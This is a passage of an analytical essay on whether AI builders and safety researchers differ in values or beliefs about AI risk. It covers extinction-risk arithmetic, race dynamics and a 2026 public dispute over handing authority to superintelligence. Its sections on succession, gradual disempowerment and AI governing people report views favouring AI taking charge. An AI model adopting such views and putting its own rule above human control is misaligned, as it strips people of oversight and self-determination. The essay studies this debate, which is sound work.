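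The result depends on counting people who may never exist. In the same essay, Bostrom considered a "person-affecting" view, on which our duties are mainly to people who exist or will exist, and extinction is bad only because it makes their lives worse. Someone who holds this view has to weigh the danger of a catastrophe against the danger of dying of old age before technology can help, and Bostrom thought they should put more emphasis on speed.

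He worked out that view in detail more than twenty years later, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026). The paper considers only the interests of people alive today and finds that they should usually want superintelligence within years. The two papers reach nearly opposite conclusions, largely because they count different people. A reader could accept every forecast in both and still have to decide whose lives to count, so the belief test would not resolve this dispute.

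Caring more about the future can also justify taking more risk. Jones reran his model of an AI that brings infinite consumption, giving much more weight to later generations. With γ at 2, the acceptable risk fell from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI didn't improve life expectancy. If AI halved the death rate, the acceptable risk rose from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer.

The 91% partly reflects an assumption that people keep having children at the same rate, so the population grows faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year, Jones gets 50%. Both figures also depend on the choice being now or never. If people could spend a century making AI safer and then have the longer lives anyway, nearly all future generations would still benefit, and Bostrom's argument for waiting would apply again.

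The two camps don't divide according to whether they prioritize present or future people. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Andreessen calls the planet "dramatically underpopulated" and looks forward to 50 billion people or more, with others settling space. This is close to the future that Bostrom described in 2003. If Andreessen gave those people full weight and thought extinction was a real possibility, then by Bostrom's reasoning he should favor slowing down.

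On the other side, Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, calls longtermism an "impractical detour" when arguing for action on AI. He is a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden and has warned about AI for years. He cares about future generations, but sees no need to argue about people a million years from now when AI may kill his readers and their families by 2030.

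In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Matthew Barnett (2026) mainly disputes the forecasts behind Bostrom's 2003 argument. He writes that housing experts can't agree on what a policy will do in twenty or thirty years, so nobody can claim to know what delaying AI will do over billions of years. He adds that an AI that wiped out humanity might build a civilisation of its own. Barnett says he doesn't disregard future generations, so part of his disagreement with longtermists is about what anyone can predict.

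### The people who would die waiting

Bostrom's 2026 paper compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. The operation might kill the patient at once, but without it the disease will do so before long. The paper rejects the comparison to Russian roulette, citing the about 170,000 people who die every day.

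His simplest calculation starts from an average of 40 more years of life per person. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that launching it kills everyone. Launching then increases expected lifespan if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. The figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the same sum would give a limit of 33%.

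Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research lowers the risk. The table gives some of his best waiting times, on the assumptions that life after superintelligence is twice as good as now, that people discount future years by 3% annually, and that they are somewhat averse to gambling with their lives:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now: 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Never launch |
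| 1% | Launch at once | 4 days | 4.4 years | 31.7 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |
| 50% | 4.4 months | 2.3 years | 3.6 years | 4.2 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk is very high and falls slowly, and the risk can still be large after the wait. If it started at 50% and fell by a tenth of its value each year, the recommended launch would come after 8.4 years, when the risk would still be about 21%.

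Bostrom advises developing the technology quickly, then pausing briefly before using it widely, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He expects safety research to advance fastest in the first months after researchers can study the finished system. But he says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. A badly designed pause could, for example, move the work into secret or military programmes, or become a permanent ban.

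Some people would gain more from an early launch than others. Those who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and may not live to see a later one, while young and comfortable people can more safely wait. Giving extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of justice do, therefore favours an earlier date. Bostrom thinks concern for relatives roughly cancels out, since grandparents would wait for their grandchildren's sake and young people would hurry for their parents' sake.

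Barnett's position is less extreme than the 97% figure. He would accept a one-year delay to reduce the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay to reduce it by one percentage point. He writes that nearly a billion people whom AI might have saved would die during those ten years. Bostrom's daily figure gives a lower total for the same period, about 620 million deaths from all causes.

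Simple arithmetic supports both of Barnett's judgements. With eight billion people alive, one percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths, while a year's delay means at most 62 million deaths that AI could have prevented. Avoiding one point of risk is therefore worth about 15 months of delay, or about two and a half years if AI would prevent only half of all deaths. The utilitarian in Bostrom's 2003 paper would accept a delay of over 10 million years for the same reduction in risk. Most of the difference comes from counting people who might exist in the future, although the larger figure also assumes that humanity would settle the universe if it survived.

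Someone who cares only about people alive today may still want a delay. In Bostrom's table, people facing a 20% risk that halves every year should wait more than two years. Joe Carlsmith similarly thinks that even entirely selfish people would probably gain from waiting a few years. Much of Barnett's disagreement with Carlsmith is about facts. Barnett thinks the risk is very low and that delay would hardly reduce it. He argues that planes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely and corrected what went wrong.

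Andreessen goes further than Barnett, writing in his manifesto that slowing AI will lead to deaths and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". This equates stopping a cure from being invented with killing the patient. Many people think killing is worse than failing to save, a moral view that forecasts about AI can't confirm or refute. They would give more weight to a death caused by a reckless launch than to a death from disease during a delay.

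In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom, Häggström objects that the calculation ignores what people want. He thinks the average person would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000, let alone 20% or 95%. This is his guess, not a survey result. A commenter on the forum copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* similarly objects to the comparison with surgery, because real patients choose whether to have an operation, while in the model a planner decides for them. People also want things that the model omits, such as happy lives for their children and a world they can understand.

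Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over as evidence that old people still value more life. More than two-thirds of the patients would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health. But this also suggests that they would not give up much of the life they have for a better one, and a better life is one of the benefits in his model.

### Liberty, precaution and consent

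Andreessen's manifesto is unusually open about its values. Under the heading "Technological Values", he praises ambition, aggression, courage, merit and competition, and writes, "We believe in risk, in leaps into the unknown." He regards advancing technology as one of the most virtuous things people can do. He calls the precautionary principle, the idea that society should hold back a technology until there is good reason to think it safe, "deeply immoral". He lists "existential risk" and "trust and safety" among the names for what he sees as a campaign against technology and life.

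Andreessen also says that the two sides differ in values. He writes that his opponents aren't bad people, but that resentment has led them to hold "mistaken values". This is his opinion of other people's motives, and he offers no evidence for it.

His case also depends heavily on beliefs. He thinks that technology can solve any material problem, that markets spread its benefits to everyone, and that people will always control it. He rejects the idea of an apocalypse without giving any probability for one, and he doesn't say what he would do if the danger were real. A person could share his love of adventure and still stop building AI if they thought it was as dangerous as Evan Hubinger does.

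Barnett makes a more careful case for "a presumption of liberty, not caution", arguing that a cautious society has to coerce people who want to experiment. He doubts that humanity would have benefited if Britain had industrialised more slowly, and says he knows of no historical case where a general policy of caution before a momentous change clearly proved right.

Häggström replies that the people exposed to a risk have a claim to liberty too. He imagines a taxi driver who asks the family in his back seat whether he should jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. He argues that AI companies are taking a risk with eight billion people and, unlike the driver, have asked hardly any of them.

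Häggström admits that nobody could carry out a large project if every person on Earth had a veto. He instead wants consent from a solid majority of the world's population, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters know enough to judge it. Barnett would presumably see this as the kind of restriction he opposes. Both defend liberty, but Barnett is concerned with people who want to innovate and Häggström with people who would bear the consequences.

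Their disagreement about liberty would matter less if they agreed about the danger. Häggström accepts small enough risks, such as one chance in 10³⁰, but his limit is far below the double-digit risk he thinks AI now poses. He also warns against applying a limit to each product separately. If each new model carried a 2% risk, Scott Aaronson's stated personal limit, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

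### Who is on record

Only a few builders have publicly stated the values in this debate. Andreessen invests in technology companies, and Barnett co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work with AI. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) describes Andreessen as someone who often says aloud what other technologists and investors think. The article attributes his opinions to a large group without measuring how many of its members agree.

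Other builders have acknowledged the trade-off. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), Jones says that developers and investors such as Sam Altman accept that AI could be more important than electricity and more dangerous than nuclear weapons. This is evidence of what they believe, but not of whether they would choose the 33% gamble or the 4.4% one.

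Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, summarised Bostrom's recent paper under a headline ending "so we should go for it". Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was describing Bostrom's argument, not endorsing it. The headline goes further than the paper, which recommends no policy. A forum commenter had predicted that people would quote the paper without its reservations.

Häggström attributes a taste for speed to Dario Amodei, based on an essay that ends with the claim that there is no time to lose. He thinks glory and ambition probably drive Amodei more than money does. Amodei has since called for a slowdown, which weakens the claim about speed but doesn't show how much risk he would accept.

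On the safety side, Häggström has written that he cares about future generations and wants broad consent before anyone builds superintelligence. Many of the critics' claims about safety researchers' values are less well documented. In an earlier post, *The standard case for delaying AI*, Barnett argues that effective altruists who favour delay usually rely on the argument from astronomical numbers of future people and on an unstated preference for the human species. He bases this on discussions and posts he has read, and concedes that it may not be what most of them think.

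At least one reader accepted the description, replying to Barnett that they were happy to value the continuation of human civilisation above an AI civilisation that had killed everyone. But only a minority of the effective altruists in AE Studio's survey put long-term causes first, so people may make Barnett's "standard case" more often than they set their priorities by it.

### Is attitude to risk a value or a temperament?

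Two people who each have a different γ would make different decisions about AI. Economists use γ to measure both how much less people care about extra wealth as they get richer and how much they dislike gambling with that wealth, and the two can vary independently. The first affects how much extra wealth matters compared with staying alive, which is a question of values. The second may be only a matter of temperament, like a fear of heights.

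Bostrom applies the same idea to years of life. He observes that most people would refuse a coin toss that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them at once, and might still refuse if $10,000 were added to the prize. Including a moderate amount of this caution, taken from health economics, changes his results only slightly. When the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best choice changes from launching immediately to waiting 1.1 years. The amount of caution he uses isn't comparable with Jones's γ, which concerns consumption.

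One way to tell a temperament from a value is to ask what someone would choose for other people. A nervous flyer may refuse to board a plane and still think airlines should be free to operate. A mountaineer may accept a 1% chance of dying on a climb but never take a child along. Both apply their attitude to danger only to themselves. Andreessen's belief in risk is more than a temperament by this test, because he presents it as an ideal for society and condemns the opposite attitude as immoral.

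Even a stated limit can reflect beliefs as well as values. Aaronson would accept a 2% risk partly because he thinks that many other things threaten humanity and that AI might protect us from them. If those threats turned out to be minor, he could lower his limit without becoming more cautious.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) gives another reason to separate personal choices from choices for everyone. In its model, a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk. An executive who takes a large risk with AI might therefore be unusually bold, or might give less weight to people who will live later.

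Nobody has yet asked builders and safety researchers how much risk they would accept for the same benefits. AE Studio measured alignment researchers' willingness to take risks but surveyed no builders. A better survey would describe the same benefits of AI to both groups and ask for the highest chance of death they would accept in exchange, first for themselves alone and then for everyone. If builders accepted more risk than safety researchers only for themselves, the difference would look like temperament. Accepting more risk for everyone as well would be much stronger evidence that the groups differ in values.

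## Whether humans must stay in charge

People who calculate how much risk to accept from AI usually treat human extinction as the main loss. A few people who work on AI think it wouldn't be a great loss if something better replaced humanity. Others would accept a future in which people survive but AI makes the important decisions. These views are the clearest candidates for a difference in final values, because people can disagree about such futures even when they agree on every forecast.

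### A handover with the facts fixed

In one thought experiment, people have built conscious, curious and kind AI minds by 2200. People have fewer and fewer children, the last human dies peacefully of old age, and the AIs go on living well for millions of years. Nobody has killed or deceived anyone. In a milder version, people survive in comfort, but AI runs society better than they did, and they can never take the power back.

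If two people accept every detail of this story, but one thinks history has gone well and the other thinks something terrible has happened, they don't disagree about the facts. We can't carry out the belief test on real forecasts, but we can here because we stipulate what happens.

People may not answer the question as posed, though. Someone who doubts that machines can feel anything will picture a universe without conscious beings. Someone else may object only that the public wasn't consulted first. Their answers reveal a difference in values about the outcome only if they would answer the same way with these concerns set aside.

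### The case for succession

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist, shared the Turing Award for helping to found reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. In a 2023 talk called "AI Succession", he said that people should prepare for AI to succeed humanity and not fear it. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that nobody can stop the research because no single authority speaks for humanity. He said that researchers will work out how intelligence functions and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain the most power over time.

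All four steps are beliefs, and a person could accept them and still dread the outcome. Sutton also expresses a value. He says people can choose whether to see the machines as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to be horrified by, and he prefers pride.

The founding e/acc posts of 2022 argue that the universe favours structures that capture and use more energy, that intelligence is very good at this, and that people should help the process along. One of them, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, states no particular allegiance to biology as the basis of intelligence and life. Even if this physics were right, it wouldn't show that the process is good, since a tendency in nature can be harmful. The argument also needs the premise that more intelligence is worth having whoever has it, which is a value judgement.

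Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market-research firm, would have humans give up control only to a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. He thinks it would have to be conscious, among other things, and doubts that companies racing each other will build one. He has therefore argued for slowing AI down, which many safety researchers also want, though he hopes for an outcome that most of them would consider a catastrophe.

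The best-known quarrel over succession is between Larry Page and Elon Musk, who says it led him to help found OpenAI. The physicist Max Tegmark witnessed one of their arguments and describes it in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). Page called digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and thought the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free. Musk kept asking why Page was so confident that digital minds wouldn't destroy everything people care about. Page at times called Musk a "speciesist", an insult Musk later recounted in his testimony.

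Tegmark's account supports Musk's, but Tegmark isn't neutral, since Musk had given $10 million to the institute Tegmark co-founded. The account also shows that Musk and Page disagreed about more than values. Musk asked what digital minds would do, and Page might have changed his mind if he had expected them to be cruel or unconscious.

Musk may have changed his view. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes him as saying that if superintelligence reached other stars, this would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system.) Teslo, a scientist and writer who had recently moved to San Francisco, overheard people there say that it would be acceptable for humanity to disappear if something better replaced it. She doesn't think this view is common.

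Many people who sound like successionists would prefer to keep humanity as well. *AI 161 Part 2: Every Debate on AI* reproduces an online exchange in which Michael Druggan wrote of passing the torch to a more intelligent species. When someone replied that they would prefer their child to live, he called this "selfish". But he then explained that in his ideal future people coexist peacefully with superintelligence, and that extinction isn't good in itself. He thinks superintelligence is valuable enough to justify the risk. He and the parent weigh superintelligence against human survival differently, and they would still disagree if they agreed on the size of the risk.

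### Why human survival and self-rule might matter in themselves

The parent in that exchange didn't claim that the child was worth more than a superintelligence. People generally think they can put their own children first without proving them superior, and they may feel the same way about humanity. The philosopher Bernard Williams defended this attitude in the essay *The Human Prejudice*. He imagined wise and well-meaning aliens who conclude that the world would be better without people. Williams thought "Which side are you on?" would be the right question to ask a human being who sided with them.

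A successionist can reply that racists and nationalists also put their own kind first. Williams's defenders would answer that those loyalties, unlike loyalty to humanity, exclude people who share a human life. Neither side can settle this disagreement with facts about AI.

The objection to AI rule is different, because AI could rule without anyone dying. Teslo asks what democracy would mean in a civilisation whose direction people no longer decide, and at what point most of humanity would consent to such an arrangement. She also doubts that people would still be useful to one another. Part of her objection is a prediction about how people would feel. The thought experiment removes that part by assuming they would be content, but her concern for self-determination remains.

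Much of the technical case against AI rule depends on forecasts. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control without any AI plotting to seize it. The paper argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests largely because they needed human workers, taxpayers and audiences. A state that lived on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies would gain by replacing people and could use the profits to influence politics, which would make the replacement harder to stop. The paper calls permanent human disempowerment an existential catastrophe.

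One reply is that a group can lose relative power without becoming worse off. Aristocrats lost much of their influence during the Industrial Revolution, but many of them lived better than their ancestors had, and few people today regret the change. The comparison assumes that the new rulers will leave the old ones prosperous, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt. If AI reliably looked after people, their argument about incentives would be much weaker, and only those who value self-rule for its own sake would still call the loss of power a catastrophe.

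The essayist Scott Alexander, in a passage that Teslo quotes, supposes that people build a godlike AI and satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned. He would "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". Dario Amodei has said that there will be many cases where people want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions than AI would. If each means what he says, Amodei would give up some good outcomes to keep people in control and Alexander would not, so more evidence about what AI can do wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

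### The dispute of November 2026

Companies began to quarrel publicly over this question in the autumn of 2026. In an October lecture at Harvard, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said the AI industry had silently accepted that machines would replace people as the driving force of society. He published the lecture the next month as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026). According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he thinks people accept this future because it seems inevitable, not because they agree that it is good.

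An employee of a large AI laboratory told Teslo much the same thing. He expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He said he would prefer a different outcome but saw no other once superintelligence arrived. His greatest fear was that everyone might die. People like him may share their critics' values completely but think humans are less likely to stay in charge.

On 25 November Axios reported a different attitude at Anthropic. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) cites anonymous people familiar with internal discussions, who said some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The word "should" makes this a claim about values as well as a forecast. But the article doesn't specify how many employees hold the view or whether they work on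 safety. It also mentions an old company slide that described a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

Mills collected several of Amodei's earlier remarks. In February 2026, Amodei said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people will really want to turn decisions over to AI. In a 2024 essay, he imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they judge worth rewarding in people. Supporters of this approach compare it to self-driving cars, arguing that it makes sense for people to drive much less once the cars are demonstrably safer than human drivers.

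Rival executives took the other side without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman said, "I want people to have the agency over the future."

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), he wrote that efficiency and security never justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He added that the argument against autocracy applies word for word to government by AI, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO怒斥让AI接管人类意志说法荒谬，并讽刺同行全在演戏* (2026). If he applies that argument consistently, good results wouldn't be enough to justify either AI rule or a dictatorship.

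Amodei opposes letting AI govern, but thinks it is clearly desirable in many cases for AI to do tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing a whole piece of software. He would consider limits on AI that improves itself. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) also reports Amodei's complaint that rivals repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

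His distinction is clear at the extremes but harder to apply in between. An AI that decides which patients get a scarce drug is performing a task, but it is also distributing resources, which is part of governing. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei didn't address his earlier remarks. It also reported that by September Claude was writing more than 90% of Anthropic's code, so the company was already delegating much of the work of building AI.

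Commentators disagree about whether to believe Amodei's denial that he supports a handover to AI. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the denial consistent with everything Amodei has said in public. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Connor Williams (2026) thinks Amodei's writing and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders make it reasonable to infer that he supports one. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) objects instead that building machines to replace people is itself undemocratic, because nobody voted for it.

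Mowshowitz thinks most AI companies and their leaders know that people don't want to hand control to AI. But he also thinks the only way to avoid that without doing something at least as bad is not to build superintelligence. If he is right, an executive who sincerely values human control may still be helping to end it. That executive and someone who wants to stop development would then disagree about whether human control can last, which is a difference in belief.

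### Builders and safety researchers on both sides

Ball told Axios that the expectation of a handover is "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, and that some people there think a handover would be good. He works for a competitor of Anthropic, but others give similar accounts. Connor Williams cites an estimate by Teslo that 30–40% of the safety community supports a handover, and that support is even higher inside AI companies. The estimate is one newcomer's impression, not a survey result. Teslo also points to *AI 2040*, a proposal by prominent members of the safety community, as the most concrete description of how a handover might work.

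Other safety researchers reject the idea. According to Mowshowitz, Jan Leike has disavowed it. Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, wants people to use AI systems to monitor other AI systems so that humans can keep control. The people who have taken a position, or to whom others attribute one, fall into all four cells of this table:

| Main work | Would accept or welcome AI in charge | Want people to stay in charge |
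|---|---|---|
| Building AI | Richard Sutton; Larry Page, as Musk and Tegmark report | Alexandr Wang, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei |
| AI safety, or writing about it | Scott Alexander, if the AI were fully aligned | Jan Leike, Boaz Barak, Kulveit and colleagues |

The table shows that someone's job is a poor guide to their answer, though it can't show which view is more common in either group. On this question, a safety researcher may agree more with someone at a rival company than with a close colleague. Some safety researchers may even be more open to AI rule than other people are, because after years of thinking about how to give a superintelligence good values, they may find it easier to imagine trusting one.

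### Whether people owe AI anything

People who disagree about AI's place in the future may also disagree about how to treat it now. On 8 October 2026 Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel" behaviour towards its models, which took effect on 12 November. The blog post *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude* (SmarterArticles, 2026) points out that the rule might protect the user's character, or the people the user talks to later, rather than the models. The ban therefore doesn't prove that Anthropic values its models as *moral patients*, beings whose interests matter for their own sake.

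In the document it uses to train Claude, Anthropic says more directly that it is "not sure whether Claude is a moral patient" but considers the question open enough to justify caution. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, quoted this passage in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (Suleyman, 2026), three weeks before the ban. He wrote that AIs don't feel, experience or suffer, and that a system trained to think it might have rights could be impossible to control. He later said that Microsoft would not adopt comparable measures, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (2026).

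Most of this disagreement is about beliefs. Suleyman is certain that AI isn't conscious, while Anthropic is uncertain, and they expect the training to have different effects. Suleyman also writes that humanity can flourish only if AIs stay unconscious, which suggests that he puts human interests first, but he doesn't say how he would treat a machine that really could suffer. Safety researchers often make his argument about control, but here a builder is using it against a company known for safety. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* that Suleyman sided with Amodei in the November dispute, so people who agree about who should govern may still disagree about AI welfare.

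The only direct comparison between safety researchers and industry comes from one item in Field's small survey of AI experts. The item stated that some AIs, now or in the future, may be moral patients with a welfare that people should care about. Overall, 57% agreed and 21% disagreed. Field concludes that support was similar across groups, but safety researchers averaged 4.29 on the five-point scale, compared with 3.29 for academics and 3.21 for people in industry.

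The gap of about one point is larger than those on several questions about risk. But the safety average appears to come from only seven people. If one of them had answered 1 instead of 5, the average would have fallen to 3.71. The statement also combines a belief, that AI may be able to suffer, with a value, that people should care if it does, and someone could reject the statement because they disagree with either one.

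A larger survey separated the two. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024. The median researcher gave a 1% chance that some AI system already had experiences such as pleasure or pain, and a 70% chance that one would by 2100. Dreksler and colleagues then asked how people should treat an AI system if they were confident that it had such experiences. This question is close to the belief test because respondents assume the main fact when they answer.

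Researchers were still divided over whether to protect such a system's welfare for its own sake, and so was the public. Both groups gave the least support to autonomy and to civil and political rights such as voting, which suggests that few of them would want AI to govern. Most researchers (59%) disagreed that developers should never build such systems, compared with only 31% of the public. But the study doesn't separate builders from safety researchers, so it doesn't show which researchers held which views.

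### Animals and human control

The alignment community is also divided over animals. In June 2026, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward polled readers of the Effective Altruism Forum on 15 statements for *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies*. They work for Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), which wants AI to care about all beings that can suffer. The polls drew 1,444 votes, about 96 per statement, on a scale from −5 to +5. Voters were most divided over the statement that AI safety neglects non-human suffering. Their votes on it had a standard deviation of 3.1 and formed a cluster on each side.

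Some of that split comes from the wording. Voters who agreed tended to compare the attention animals receive with how much suffering is at stake, while those who disagreed compared it with what most people think, so both could be right. Voters disagreed much less about whether compassion should be among the traits that alignment promotes, and 89% said it should.

CaML also polled 14 researchers privately. They leaned towards thinking that extra work on preventing suffering on an enormous scale matters more than extra work on existential risk (+1.2), while forum voters leaned the other way (−1.2). CaML accepted a commenter's criticism that about five of the 14 worked mainly on animal welfare or digital sentience. Forum voters aren't necessarily safety researchers either, so neither figure measures opinion across the field.

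The comments show why animals matter to who should be in charge. One voter argued that AI aligned with people won't care much about animals because most people don't. Others predict that cheap synthetic meat will end factory farming anyway. Another commenter called efforts to control AI a waste of time and wanted it aligned with "universalized" values. Even if everyone agreed about the future of meat, a person who gives animals' suffering as much weight as human suffering would have a reason to want AI that sometimes overrules people.

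## What pay, competition and careers explain

Executives who say they want people to stay in charge of the future but keep building AI may be hypocrites. Competition could also explain their behavior, because it can lead two companies with the same values and forecasts to take steps that both wish neither had taken.

### A race that neither company wants

Suppose two companies both want to avoid a disaster and to lead the market, and agree about how dangerous AI is. Each has to choose between slowing down for safety and racing ahead. The table shows how good each outcome is for company A, followed by company B:

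| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by slowing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Both race and get 1, though each would have got 3 if both had slowed. Promising to slow down doesn't help, because each would gain by breaking the promise.

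The result changes if a company that races alone gets only 2, perhaps because it expects a reckless lead to end in an accident that would hurt it too. A company now does better to slow if its rival slows, but still does better to race if its rival races. Let q be the chance that B slows. Slowing is worth 3q to A and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so A should slow if it trusts B enough to put q above one half. In the original game, racing is worth 3q + 1, which is always 1 more than slowing, so A should race however much it trusts B.

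A law could get both companies to slow down even if they don't trust each other. If racing carried a penalty of more than 1, each company would do better by slowing down, even in the original game, and neither would have to pay the penalty. A company may therefore gain from a rule that restricts it, as long as the rule also restricts its rival.

Two companies that face the same choice every year can also each threaten to race permanently if the other ever races. With the original payoffs, the threat works if each company values next year's result at least a third as much as this year's. But each must know what the other is doing. The threat also fails if one victory would end the contest, as some people expect if a company builds AI that can rapidly improve itself.

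People who work at AI companies describe their situation in similar terms. More than a thousand of them signed a letter in July 2026 acknowledging that no laboratory was in a position to slow down alone. Axios covered the problem under the headline *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In his September essay, Amodei argued that coordination would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But American competition law may discourage such coordination. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) warns that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even joint safety testing.

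The companies in the game share values only in the sense that each wants the same thing for itself, like two parents who each want the last school place for their own child. If both companies cared only about what happened to humanity, they would score each outcome the same way, for example 3 if both slowed down, 2 if one raced and 1 if both raced. Each would then slow down regardless of what the other did.

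The dilemma returns, though, if each company thinks it is the more responsible of the two. At least one of them would be wrong, but each would see its own lead as the best outcome for humanity and its rival's as the worst. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that its staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first", on the theory that no rival would act as responsibly (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

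Building AI is weak evidence of a person's values. Suppose, using invented figures, that 95% of executives who care little about extinction would race to build AI in a competitive market, and that 80% of those who care deeply would too. If we first thought the two types equally common, seeing an executive race should raise our estimate that they care little from 50% to only 54%.

Competition explains the behaviour of companies better than that of their employees. An engineer who resigns doesn't cause the company to lose the market to a competitor, so pay, colleagues and career prospects are more likely reasons to stay.

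### Whether incentives change beliefs

In the game, both companies see the danger clearly and race anyway. A separate claim is that pay and status change what people believe, so that a builder sincerely comes to think the danger is small. A survey would then find a difference in beliefs that incentives had produced.

The simplest version of this claim is that owning shares in an AI company makes people complacent about the risks. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, gave some evidence against it in his response to Coxon's resignation. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior employees usually own more shares, so if owning shares made people complacent, they should be the least worried. But this was Marks's impression, and he may have been thinking mainly of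 Anthropic, which attracted worried people from the start.

Incentives may affect other beliefs more than the belief that AI is safe. People can feel comfortable working for an AI company without thinking that AI is safe if they believe that their employer is safer than its rivals, or that someone else will build the technology anyway. Coxon told Mills (2026), for *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China could help people justify pushing ahead.

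In his November essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That commitment depends heavily on whether its leaders would notice if they were wrong about safe development being possible. When Coxon resigned, the company was preparing to sell shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and Karpf notes that it was boasting of a $30 trillion potential market. Its leaders would have had an enormous financial reason to keep believing that safe development was possible, though they might still have been right.

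### Selection and conversion

If people at AI companies worry less than others do, it may be because people who are already hopeful about AI are more likely to take such jobs (selection). Or the work, the pay and contact with other builders may make them more hopeful (conversion). Either would explain why researchers in firms were more likely than others to tell the University College London team that the public worries too much.

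Selection continues after people are hired. If a company has 100 employees, 40 of them worried about extinction, and 20 of the worried ones resign, the share of worried employees falls from 40% to 25% without anyone changing their mind. Someone who surveyed the company before and after could easily conclude that employees had become less worried.

Amodei's account of recruitment is mainly about selection. He writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice it was known for. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If so, applicants' values also change companies' incentives. But Amodei is describing his own company's success and gives no figures.

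To separate selection from conversion, researchers would need to survey people when they apply for jobs and again a few years later. They could then compare those who were hired with those who narrowly missed out. If the two groups started with similar views but those who were hired became less worried, the job would be the likely cause. If the groups already differed when they applied, at least part of the difference would come from selection.

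Researchers could also check whether employees' opinions change when they first own their shares, which Coxon said happened after six months at Anthropic. A sudden change would suggest that money mattered, because new colleagues and information would probably have a more gradual effect. Nobody seems to have followed AI employees in this way, but economists have done something similar with doctors.

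### What drug companies' money does to medicine

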